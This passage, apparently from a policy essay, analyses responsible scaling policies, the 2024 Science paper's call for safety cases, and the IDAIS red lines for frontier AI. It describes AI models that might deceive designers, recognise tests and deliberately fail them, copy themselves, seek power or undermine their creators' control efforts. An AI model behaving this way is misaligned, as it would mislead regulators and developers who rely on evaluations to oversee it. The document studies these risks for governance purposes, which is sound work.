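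Campos was harshest about the exception for reckless competitors, which he called the "white knight clause". The clause allowed a company to race ahead because it trusted itself more than its competitors, as every company does. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version, and objected more to ARC Evals offering the full version to everybody else.

### A route to regulation, or a pause with conditions

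The main defenders of scaling policies did not claim that the policies were enough. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of their intellectual content, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023) that the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer. He thought a company that published its rules gave outsiders something definite to criticise and governments tested procedures to build on. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought the policies made regulation harder. METR added a similar statement to its proposal on 26 October, after readers worried that it was offering scaling policies as a substitute for law.

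Christiano thought a very good policy could cut the risk of catastrophe perhaps tenfold. He also thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not being "responsible". He accepted that a more pessimistic person might expect a risk above 10% even if every developer had a very good policy. Even a 1% risk is about ten times the level at which a developer should wait in the earlier worked example of Wasil's first argument. Christiano's defence therefore rests mainly on his view of the alternatives. He believed a lasting global pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk further, but that governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger.

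Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's scaling policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that people campaigning for a pause presumably had some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign for companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. His plan relied on capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do something if it tried, and safety evaluations, which measure whether it would try. While models were weak, companies could rely mostly on capability evaluations to rule out a takeover. Once a model might be able to take over, the developer would have to show that it understood the model well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions. If it couldn't show this, it would have to stop scaling until it could.

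Hubinger admitted that nobody yet knew how to test for such understanding, and wanted every policy to include an explicit placeholder for the test. Governments would adopt the scheme early and make the test compulsory once it existed. He too put the burden of proof on developers, but only for models above a certain level of capability. Until models reached that level, the scheme depended on capability evaluations, which he believed companies could make reliable with careful engineering. Anthropic's policy was less confident, as its remark about upper bounds shows, and METR wrote that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

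One reader replied that when a company pauses until it believes itself safe, the competitive pressure that made it scale also gives it a reason to avoid pausing and to end any pause as soon as it can. If the limits came from outside, the reader wrote, society should ask for more, and developers should have to "show to those outside organizations that scaling is safe". Hubinger also wanted governments to impose the rules eventually, but as the reader's reply pointed out, no one in the meantime had both the power and the incentive to stop a company from scaling.

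Hubinger also answered Campos, agreeing that the existing policies were insufficient. He said their real disagreement was about whether putting those policies into law would help or hinder better laws later. Campos feared there would be too little time to correct a bad first law, while Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to bring many more chances to do so. Neither had much evidence, since both were forecasting politics.

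Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea with ARC Evals, conceded more to the critics than either of the other defenders. Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready*, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now." He supported scaling policies as a compromise that people who disagreed about the danger could all accept, and thought that regulation should almost certainly be stricter. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties are a reason to read his defence carefully, although the pause he said he preferred would have cost both companies a great deal.

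### The case for starting badly

In December 2024 Karnofsky argued more fully for imperfect policies in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He observed that the American nuclear regulator's risk assessments deal with a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core. AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do, and the systems that worried people most did not exist yet, so there were no accidents to study and no failure rates to calculate. Reaching the standards of a mature industry could take decades. Karnofsky (2024) wrote that companies should instead treat risk management as they treat their products, by putting out an early version, using it and fixing the problems they find. He thought critics should ask how often a company revised its policy rather than complain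 that the first version lacked rigour.

Karnofsky's best point is that solid evidence about a danger may be impossible to get until somebody has built a system that clearly poses it. If so, demanding the evidence beforehand amounts to forbidding the system. This applies to Miotti and Wasil's proposal as much as to anyone's. They could accept such a ban, at least for private companies, whereas Karnofsky thought a long delay unrealistic.

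The comparison with products has a weakness. A company survives a bad product and learns from its customers' complaints, but it may not get to learn from a catastrophic failure. Campos had raised a version of this in 2023, when he asked for an example from any industry of voluntary rules becoming much stronger within five years. He could think of aviation, but it had improved over decades, one crash after another. Karnofsky himself noted that companies had published few revisions so far.

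He was also wary of copying this approach into law, because each change to a law means a new political fight. One of his suggestions was to require companies to publish their risk practices, with features such as outside audits, but let them decide the details. Such a law would make developers produce evidence but would let them proceed even if the evidence was inconclusive.

### What a company must show after the alarm

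Whether a scaling policy puts the burden of proof on a developer depends on what the developer must show once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to have security that would make theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely, and theft by a government expensive, before it continued training a model that had reached ASL-3. This standard specified a result, which is better than a list of tasks. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had met the standard, and Christiano knew of nobody who had yet worked out suitable audits.

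To release the model, Anthropic needed experts to search for danger and fail to find it. The search would be serious, taking at least many dozens of hours on each subject and perhaps including experiments that compared people who had access to the model with similar people who did not. Still, finding nothing would only be an absence of evidence of danger. Anthropic would have needed a positive argument for safety, supported by outside audits, only at ASL-4. That requirement would have come close to what Miotti and Wasil were asking for, but in 2023 it was a sketch that Anthropic expected to change.

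Strict requirements for models above a danger threshold do no good if testing never finds a model above it. The company runs the tests and bears the consequences, so it has a motive to find that its model is still below the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic later acknowledged this incentive in its own policy. The remedy is to make the company show that its model is below the threshold, and to treat the model as dangerous if the company can't. The company would then bear the burden of proof at the first test, as Miotti and Wasil wanted.

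Anthropic did something like this in May 2025. Its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and Anthropic (2026) says that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, deciding the doubtful case against itself. Those safeguards were manageable, but stopping development would have set the company back far more, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewriting of the policy, thought that a company pausing alone in such a doubtful case would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm, while its competitors carried on. A burden of proof set by law would have applied to the competitors as well.

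## How did the 2024 Science paper come to demand safety cases?

On 24 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect and a week before the British summit, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, calling for new safety research and much firmer government oversight. The 24 authors included Andrew Yao, who like Bengio and Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Stuart Russell and the economist Daniel Kahneman. They wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They did not yet ask developers to prove that their systems were safe.

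Under the October text, governments would be mainly responsible for finding dangers. Regulators would get access to advanced systems before deployment and test them for abilities such as copying themselves or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Developers would be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, but someone would have to show afterwards that they could have done so. Governments would also be ready to license exceptionally capable future systems. A developer could release a less capable model despite doubts about its safety, as long as it failed no test.

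The press focused on other points. Mukherjee's Reuters report, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023), led with the spending demand and then covered legal liability. TIME observed that the recommendations "do not break new ground" and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May.

### A clause added in November

In November, Bengio and colleagues released a revised preprint. In the passage on safety standards, they added a sentence asking that the standards follow best practice in risk management, including "putting the onus on companies to show" that the risks from their plans would stay acceptably low. The next sentence begins "They should also hold frontier AI developers and owners legally accountable". In the October version, "they" meant the regulators, but after the insertion it seems to mean the standards.

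The clause's only support was a reference to ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard that offers guidance on managing AI risks. This guidance can help a company assess its own risks but doesn't oblige it to satisfy anyone else. The clause also didn't specify who would decide whether a company had shown enough.

Four of the authors (Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang) had convened the first IDAIS meeting in October. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the resulting statement on 31 October, between the two versions of the preprint. That statement also asked developers to satisfy regulators, so the meeting may have prompted the clause, though the dates alone don't prove it. In the same revision, the authors strengthened a passage that had called for governments to be prepared to pause the development of exceptionally capable systems. In November they added that governments should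 be able to halt deployment and restrict how far such systems could act on their own in important social roles.

### A paragraph in *Science*

The version in *Science* appeared on 20 May 2024, the day before a second AI Safety Summit opened in Seoul. It had a 25th author, the computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell. It also had a paragraph headed "Safety Cases", where Bengio and colleagues argued against considering the coming powerful systems "safe unless proven unsafe". They wrote that frontier AI developers should therefore "carry the burden of proof" and show that their plans keep risks "within acceptable limits".

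"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called for developers to justify their plans with a safety case. Its claims would have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show them to be wrong. "No tester can get working attack code out of our model within 100 hours" is falsifiable because a tester might do it, whereas "We designed our model responsibly" is too vague to test. The safety case would identify hazards, describe the safeguards, show that the system will not cross certain red lines, and model possible outcomes to assess the risk.

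The reference list suggests where the method came from. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues had adapted it to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*, and one of them, David Krueger, also co-wrote the *Science* paper. Bengio and colleagues cited that work along with safety-case guidance from Europe's air traffic organisation, American guidance on infusion pumps (which deliver drugs into a patient's body) and a British Ministry of Defence procedure. These match the three industries they gave as models: aviation, medical devices and defence software. They still cited the ISO guidance, but now as one of eight references.

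It is unclear how closely all 25 authors considered the final wording. Kahneman died before publication, and in a discussion beneath the abstract by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, a co-author explained the decision to keep his name on the paper. The co-author recalled that the others had not gone through another round of approval for the last edits either. The paragraph on safety cases may well have been in place before those edits.

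Another co-author had praised the October release by Bengio and colleagues for having "no participation from industry". This can only mean that no company took part as an organisation, because Pieter Abbeel was president of a robotics firm, Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Gillian Hadfield had been a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023.

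The *Science* paragraph names who must show safety (developers of frontier AI) and who must be convinced (governments, with the help of auditors), but it gives no standard of proof. A regulator therefore wouldn't know whether to accept a developer's best estimate or insist on 95% confidence. The timing is also unclear. Elsewhere, the paper says only that developers should address risks "before taking high-risk actions", which might mean training, internal use or release. The word "plans" in the paragraph does allow for an early start, since a company plans a model before building it.

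"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also asked developers both to keep risks within limits and to show that their systems would not cross red lines. The first requirement concerns how probable and how bad the harm is, while the second concerns what a system does. A model might cross no red line and still push the total risk over the limit, for instance by making many moderately harmful crimes easier. A developer would need to know whether it had to pass both tests.

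### "Within acceptable limits" or "cannot cause harm"?

The University of Oxford's press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, published the same day as the paper, words the demand differently. According to its summary, the researchers want governments to make AI companies "demonstrate their systems cannot cause harm".

| Text | Date | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
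| First release | October 2023 | No general duty to show safety |
| Revised preprint | November 2023 | Its plans keep risks "below an acceptable level" |
| *Science* | May 2024 | Its plans keep risks "within acceptable limits" |
| Oxford press release | May 2024 | Its systems "cannot cause harm" |

The press release turns a demand that is hard to meet into an impossible one. Aviation, which the release mentions as a model, doesn't work this way. If a type of aircraft has exactly the permitted failure rate of one in a billion per flight-hour, and the fleet flies 50 million hours a year, the regulator should expect a failure that prevents safe flight and landing about once every 20 years. The aircraft is within acceptable limits even though it can cause harm.

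The press release also replaces "plans" with "systems". A plan can include security for the model's weights, limits on who may use it, and monitoring to catch misuse. A company might therefore have a model capable of great harm but a plan that keeps the risk low. That company would fail under the press release's wording because of what the model could do if misused.

Press officers shorten things, so the phrase is not good evidence of the authors' considered view, but it gave opponents an easy target. In the same release, Russell predicted that companies would complain that regulations were too hard to satisfy, and called that complaint "ridiculous". But the companies would have been right to complain if the regulations had required proof that a general-purpose system cannot cause harm.

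### The argument for the rule

The case that Bengio and colleagues made in *Science* for putting the burden on developers has four premises:

1. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they "cannot reliably rule them out".
2. Governments may be unable to build quickly the expertise they would need to evaluate AI systems reliably themselves.
3. Developers have detailed experience of their own systems, which a safety case can draw on.
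4. It is easier to show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited, so people who disagree about how advanced AI will become can accept the same rule.

The premise about tests is well supported. Bengio and colleagues noted in the preprint that GPT-4 could not act on its own when it was released, but people quickly adapted it to browse the web, carry out chemistry experiments and operate other AI models. They also wrote that some capabilities are discovered only well after deployment, citing the finding that language models reason much better when prompted to write out their intermediate steps. A tester who didn't know this would have underestimated every model tested. A clean result therefore shows only what a model failed to do under one set of conditions, with the methods known at the time.

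The *Science* paper therefore called for large safety margins in decisions that depend on a model staying below a red line. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 50 out of 100 hacking tasks, and that later improvements have sometimes added 30 tasks to a model's score. A developer could then rely on a test result only if the model completed fewer than 20. If better testing revealed most of a model's hidden ability in advance, so that later improvements added at most 10 tasks, the developer could rely on any result below 40. Better tests would help developers as well as the public, because more models would pass.

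The premise that governments lack the expertise to test AI models is plausible. According to the press release, the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, against $6.7 billion for the FDA. The comparison is loose, because the FDA also oversees food and many other products, but that is unlikely to explain a 670-fold gap. The premise also creates a problem for the paper's own proposal, because a government without the expertise to test a model may also be unable to find the flaw in a long technical argument about one. Reviewing is somewhat easier than testing from scratch, since a reviewer has to find only one serious flaw, but a reviewer who doesn't understand the subject may not find any.

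Shifting the burden of proof to developers does help in one respect. When officials can't tell whether a system is safe, the developer has to wait instead of going ahead, so it has a reason to explain the evidence clearly and perhaps to support a better-funded regulator. This works only if officials are willing to admit that they can't tell. An understaffed agency under pressure might approve any system it can't find fault with, which would in practice put the burden of proof back on the agency.

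Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but the authors had also stressed how little even developers understand. They wrote in the preprint that AI systems' decision-making is opaque, and that "so far, we can only test large models via trial and error". A maker of infusion pumps can explain what each part does and how it might fail. An AI developer can describe how it trained a model, and has far more test results than anyone else, but often can't explain why the model behaves as it does. Developers' greater knowledge is a good reason to make them supply the evidence, as Wasil had argued a year earlier, but a much weaker reason to expect that evidence to be adequate.

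The premise about disagreement is the most original of the four. People who expect AI to remain fairly weak should not mind the rule much, because developers can easily show that weak systems are safe. People who expect dangerous systems soon get strict scrutiny of those systems. The two groups can therefore agree on a law without first settling their disagreement.

But the demand for safety cases is hard to reconcile with the premise that tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities, because a developer then can't easily show that its model lacks them. The two are compatible only for models far below the danger level. In the hacking example, a developer can make a simple safety case for a model that completes five tasks, but not for one that completes 35 until testing improves. The best models have been moving into this uncertain range, as Anthropic found with biological risk in May 2025.

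The rule also settles disagreements only about how capable AI will become. For people who expect very capable but harmless systems, the rule could be a burden from the start. Others would accept the rule but dispute the limit. The conclusion drawn from a clean test also depends on the starting estimate of danger, so the dispute about AI's future would shift to the regulator's choice of assumptions, where fewer people would see it.

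The computer scientist Dawn Song, one of the 2024 paper's 25 authors, later co-wrote a *Science* article that takes a different approach to expert disagreement. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) suggested that when experts disagree about a category of risk, policymakers should explore ways to produce evidence faster. Placing the burden of proof on developers would help, since it gives them a strong reason to study their own systems. But they would be producing the evidence with a particular conclusion in mind, so governments would still need to fund research by people with no stake in the result.

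None of the four premises explains why doubtful cases should be decided against the developer. That conclusion also depends on Wasil's first argument, that a wrong release would be much worse than a needless delay. The authors believed this, and wrote elsewhere in the paper that advanced AI could "cause irreversible damage". Readers who don't share that belief could accept all four premises and ask only that developers publish their evidence.

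### Would developers be judging themselves?

A company that writes the safety case for its own product has an incentive to find it convincing. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" addresses this problem by giving governments an active role, saying they "are not passive recipients of safety cases". Governments would set the risk thresholds and turn best practices into rules. They would also employ experts and outside auditors to assess each case, run their own tests, and hold developers liable if their safety claims later proved false.

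On paper, this removes most of the problem. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company choose the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results, whereas under the *Science* proposal it would only assemble the evidence. Bengio and colleagues also wanted auditors to work on site from the start of a model's development, with access to its inner workings and permission to train it further. Auditors need that permission because a safeguard may hide a dangerous ability without removing it, and a little extra training can sometimes bring the ability back.

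*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* describes what happens without such outsiders. It is a critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic. MIRI complains that AI labs present themselves as responsible managers of risk "without showing their work". If the labs really believe that the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low, MIRI wants them to state that chance in numbers that others can criticise. A compulsory safety case, measured against a limit set by government, would force them to do so.

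A written argument is also easier to attack than a general assurance. Buhl and colleagues expected the explicit structure to help both developers and outsiders spot shortcomings in a developer's risk assessment. They also valued its flexibility, because developers can choose methods that suit a particular system, and the requirement won't go out of date when methods change. But this flexibility also lets a developer build its case from the most favorable evidence. Tests run by the government would be the main protection against this, but it's unclear whether the government has anyone able to run them.

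Unlike ordinary liability for harm, liability for false claims can apply before anyone gets hurt. If a developer claims that nobody can get attack code from its model within 100 hours, and an independent researcher does it in three, a regulator can penalize the developer for the false claim. Developers would soon learn to make vaguer claims, so the regulator would also need the power to reject claims for being vague.

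Liability is a much weaker deterrent against catastrophe. Suppose that a release carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and that the company has $100 billion to lose. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only a tenth of that, $1 billion, because the courts can't take more than it has. And if humans lost control of AI, there might be no court to sue in. Penalties after the fact are therefore unreliable in the cases that most worry the authors.

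The proposed division of labour between developers and government is enough only if the government can reject a safety case and has staff skilled enough to know when it should. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called for "enforceable consequences" but did not specify what would follow from an unconvincing safety case. If the government could not stop a developer, the developer would still decide whether to proceed, though it would have to do so more openly.

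### Milestones, licences and interim promises

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposed strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI systems reached certain capability milestones, and relax if progress slowed. The milestone would determine how much protection a system needed, and the developer would use a safety case to argue that it had provided that protection. For exceptionally capable systems, such as those that might escape human control, the paper called on governments to be prepared to require a licence for development and to halt work until adequate protections were ready.

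Any scheme of this kind depends on somebody noticing that a model has reached a milestone. If developers had to make a safety case only after a test found a dangerous capability, they would not have to make one when testing missed it, and the proposal would share the main weakness of the scaling policies. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" avoids this by placing the burden on "developers of frontier AI" in general. On the most sensible reading, every frontier developer would have to make a case. A developer with a weak model would argue that the model is far below the milestone, and one with a stronger model would have to show that its safeguards work.

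Their interim measure lacks this protection. Until regulations were complete, they asked major companies for "if-then" commitments, which are specific safety measures a company will take "if specific red-line capabilities are found" in its systems. Somebody has to find the capability first, which is the arrangement Miotti and Wasil had attacked in October 2023. But the authors wanted independent scrutiny of these commitments. BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* reports that they had already warned in 2023 that responsible scaling policies could not replace regulation. In *Science* they added that regulators should use the best companies' commitments to inform standards for everybody.

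Critics of the licensing proposal complained that only large companies could afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME in October 2023 that this was a "completely false argument", because the burden would fall only on those developing the largest and most capable models. That would spare small firms building modest products, but a small firm that reached the frontier would have to pay for the same safety case as Google. Russell called the suspicion that large companies were pushing for regulation to shut out smaller ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He pointed out that tens of thousands of cafés and restaurants open every year under more regulation than AI companies face. Unlike a café owner, though, an AI developer in 2023 could not look up what an inspector would want and did not know how to provide it, so nobody could say what a licence would cost.

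The authors timed both main releases for summits. Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer and co-author, said in the press release that it was time "to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments". The head of a Canadian research institute that counted five of the authors as members expected their recommendations to be "on the table in South Korea", according to the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). The *Science* paper came out the day before the Seoul summit, too late to change much of what diplomats had already negotiated. The companies' commitments in Seoul were closer to the interim promises the authors had proposed than to a duty to convince a regulator.

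## What did Chinese and Western scientists jointly ask developers to show?

Six of the *Science* paper's authors had already asked for developers to have a duty to convince regulators in October 2023, at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Each dialogue brings together senior scientists from China and the West for a few days to agree on a joint statement. Bengio and Russell convened the first one with Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Four more have followed, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

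Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. He credited Pugwash with helping to bring about several arms control treaties. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he had a reason to think well of it. Like the Pugwash scientists, IDAIS signatories can't bind anyone, but some of them work for companies that would have to supply the evidence. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance among the Beijing signatories, and an Anthropic researcher among those in Venice.

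### Oxford: satisfying the regulator

At its first meeting, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford, IDAIS (2023) recommended that developers "demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross certain red lines. Developers would have to do this before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training.

The phrase puts both legal burdens on the developer, because a regulator doesn't have to prove any danger and is not satisfied while it remains unsure. The signatories also wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level and to require independent audits and comprehensive risk assessments. Those measures would produce evidence but would not by themselves stop a developer. An unusual one would require developers to tell the authorities in advance how they expected their systems to behave in outside tests and after release. If a developer's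 predictions kept turning out wrong, a regulator would have good reason to doubt its other claims about the system.

The signatories recommended defining red lines but did not define any themselves. They also proposed requiring operators to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy. This is hard to do once a developer has let the public download a model's weights, because nobody can be sure of finding all the copies. For such models, nearly all the protection would have to come from the evidence supplied before release.

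The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ on this requirement. In English, developers "should demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, while in Chinese they "must prove" it (必须…证明) "in order to obtain the regulators' approval". The Chinese wording therefore describes a licensing requirement, whereas the English could describe a serious conversation with an official. The Chinese version may also cover fewer models. It most naturally limits both duties to the most advanced models, but the English leaves unclear whether the duty before deployment applies to those models or to all of them.

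Two of the conveners went further in the press release. Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems. Russell added that if they could not, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." In the joint statement, the scientists asked for evidence during training, when there is at least a partly trained model to examine. Bengio wanted it before training, when there is no system to test, which may be why he spoke of the safety of an "approach". Russell stated the consequence of failure, which the English text of the joint statement does not spell out.

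### Beijing: five red lines

The second dialogue took place on 10 and 11 March 2024, in partnership with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. Hinton joined the group there. The signatories now proposed five red lines, which IDAIS described as a non-exhaustive list:

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the line limits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Ability |
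| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Behaviour |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons | Effect on users |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Ability |
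| Deception | Be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | Ability |

A line about ability is stricter than one about behaviour. A model that can copy itself without help has crossed the first line even if it has never done so, and the developer can't use good monitoring as a defence. The line also covers the creation of new AI systems as capable as the original. Because it mentions both approval and assistance, a company would still cross it by giving its model permission to build a successor and then leaving it to work unaided. The line on power seeking is about behaviour, so a model may be able to gain influence as long as it doesn't do so unduly.

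Unlike crossing the other four lines, crossing the deception line need not hurt anyone directly, but it can make the evidence about the other four unreliable. If a model that can break into banks recognises a test of that ability and deliberately fails it, the developer reports in good faith that the model lacks the ability, and the regulator approves it. A developer would therefore need to show first that its model does not cross the deception line, and could not rely only on tests of the same kind, because a deceptive model might pass those too.

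The wording is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because a model can "cause" its designers to misunderstand it without intending to deceive them. Read literally, it might cover earlier models that people underestimated because they hadn't yet found the best way to prompt them. It is too narrow because the word "consistently" allows a model to mislead its testers occasionally, which could be enough to mislead a regulator if it happens on the test the regulator relies on.

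The signatories then put the burden of proof on developers more plainly than at Oxford, writing that "the onus should be on developers to convincingly demonstrate" that systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. But they no longer specified who had to be convinced or before which step. The sentence on onus appears in a passage about measurement, separate from the recommendations on regulation. Those recommendations would have governments register large models and training runs, and give governments "levers" to stop the spread and use of dangerous ones. A government with these levers might still have to show that a model was dangerous before using them.

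The three suggested kinds of evidence are far from equivalent. A rigorous test reports what happened in a number of trials. A quantitative guarantee puts a limit on what will happen later, which takes many more trials than people tend to expect. If a model crosses a line with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no crossing in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

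$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean trials, a developer could therefore say that the rate was probably below 0.1%. If people used the model a million times a day, that would still allow up to 1,000 crossings daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and that assumption fails if the model can distinguish the two. A mathematical proof would avoid sampling by showing that a crossing is impossible under certain assumptions about the system and its surroundings. The signatories joined the three with "or", so a developer could read them as accepting tests alone.

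They paid more attention to what would happen if only some countries adopted these rules. An international audit would check whether each country's regulations met a global standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. A developer could then no longer escape the duty by moving to a more lenient country, unless it was willing to sell only there. This partly addresses the worry that a careful company would fall behind its competitors, but it requires the largest economies to agree on the audit and to exclude one another from their markets if they fail it.

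On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm". That September, in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said, without giving examples, that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a source for their policies. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) judged that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but that their immediate priority was innovation for economic growth.

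### Venice: a safety case above the threshold

By the third dialogue, in September 2024, the *Science* paper had come out with its demand for safety cases. The Venice signatories took up the idea and built a procedure around it, the Safety Assurance Framework. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), it works like this:

1. Every frontier developer must demonstrate to its national authorities that the systems it develops or deploys will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.
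2. Experts set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability suggesting that a model may cross a red line or come close to one.
3. A model below these thresholds needs only limited testing.
4. For a model above them, the developer submits a "high-confidence safety case". Outside auditors check its claims, with access to the company's staff, systems and records.
5. After release, the developer and the authorities keep watching the model, and automatic checks shut it down if it operates outside the conditions that the safety case covered.

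The Beijing statement set red lines that no system should cross, but a developer who waits for a test to show a crossing has waited too long. The early-warning thresholds solve this problem by bringing in the stricter rules well before a system reaches a red line, much like the margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The signatories presented their framework as a way to build on such policies and make them consistent.

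The scientists also adopted a weakness of the policies, because the strict rules apply only once someone finds that a model is above a threshold. When read with its first step, the framework does require developers to show that weaker models are safe too. But if authorities ask only for limited testing below the threshold, a model wrongly judged weak gets the least scrutiny. Independent auditors would help if they checked how hard the company had tried to bring out the model's abilities.

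The automatic checks would extend the developer's burden of proof beyond release. For example, a safety case might argue that a model can't spread because it has no internet access. If a customer later connected it to the internet, that argument would no longer hold, and the model would shut down until the developer had a new argument. The signatories wanted this partly because AI systems increasingly interact with each other, and nobody can test every combination in advance.

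The signatories were less clear about timing. In their summary, developers must make a safety case "prior to deploying" a model above the thresholds. In the detailed section, states could require independent experts to approve the case "prior to further training or deployment". If a model passed an early-warning threshold halfway through training, the company could, under the summary, finish training it and perhaps use it internally for months before writing a safety case. Under the detailed section, a state could make the company stop training at that point. The press release followed the summary and did not mention that the scientists had considered halting training.

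The wording is weakest on expert approval, the step that would decide a doubtful case against the developer. Developers "must" demonstrate that their systems will not cross red lines, and they "should" submit a safety case, but states "could" require experts to approve it.

### Two definitions of a safety case

The Venice signatories defined a safety case as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that a system's design is safe. This is narrower than the usual meaning, in which quantitative analysis can be only part of the case. The example by Buhl and colleagues relied partly on expert advice.

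The authorities receive the case and independent experts may approve it, but its quality is judged by whether it would convince scientists in general. No institution can make that judgment on their behalf. Scientists also disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, so a case that convinced those who expect little danger might not convince the Venice signatories. In practice the regulator would have to choose which experts to consult, and that choice could determine the outcome.

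Gardels printed the recommendations at length in his essay, but with a different definition, in which developers show that their design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". He was probably working from a different draft, because the passages on funding differ too. In his version, funding for independent safety research should eventually reach a third of global spending on AI research and development. The statement IDAIS issued has "a significant fraction" instead.

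The two definitions could lead to opposite decisions. A company with excellent statistics from millions of trials, but no idea why its model behaves well, might convince many scientists with its quantitative analysis, yet it would fail Gardels's requirement to explain. Another company might explain clearly how its safeguards work and give sound reasons to think the risk is low, without being able to calculate it. It could pass under Gardels's wording and fail under the official one. Gardels's wording also allows for some remaining probability of harm, though it doesn't specify how low is low enough, while the official wording describes the design only as "safe".

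Side by side, the statements of 2023 and 2024 ask for the following:

| Dialogue | What developers must show | To whom | Before which step | By what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | No crossing of red lines, not yet defined | Regulators | Deployment; also during training for the most advanced models | Not specified |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No crossing of red lines, five of them named | Not specified | Not specified | Rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs |
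| Venice, September 2024 | No crossing of red lines; above early-warning thresholds, a safe design | National authorities, perhaps also independent experts | Deployment, perhaps also further training | Limited testing below the thresholds, a quantitative safety case above them |

### Shanghai and London

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and focused on AI systems that deceive people. In its statement, the signatories again demanded that developers provide safety assurance. By the organisers' account, this meant rigorous evaluations, attempts by testers to make the system misbehave, and monitoring before and after deployment. The signatories also called for global red lines that outsiders could verify, and for research on systems that are safe by design.

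Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found that much of this echoed earlier statements. (Concordia AI follows AI safety in China, and its chief executive was one of the signatories.) The biggest change was in how the scientists described the danger, which earlier statements had placed mostly in the future. The scientists now wrote that some existing systems had shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". That comes close to saying that a system had crossed the Beijing line on deception, though that line covers only systems that can deceive "consistently".

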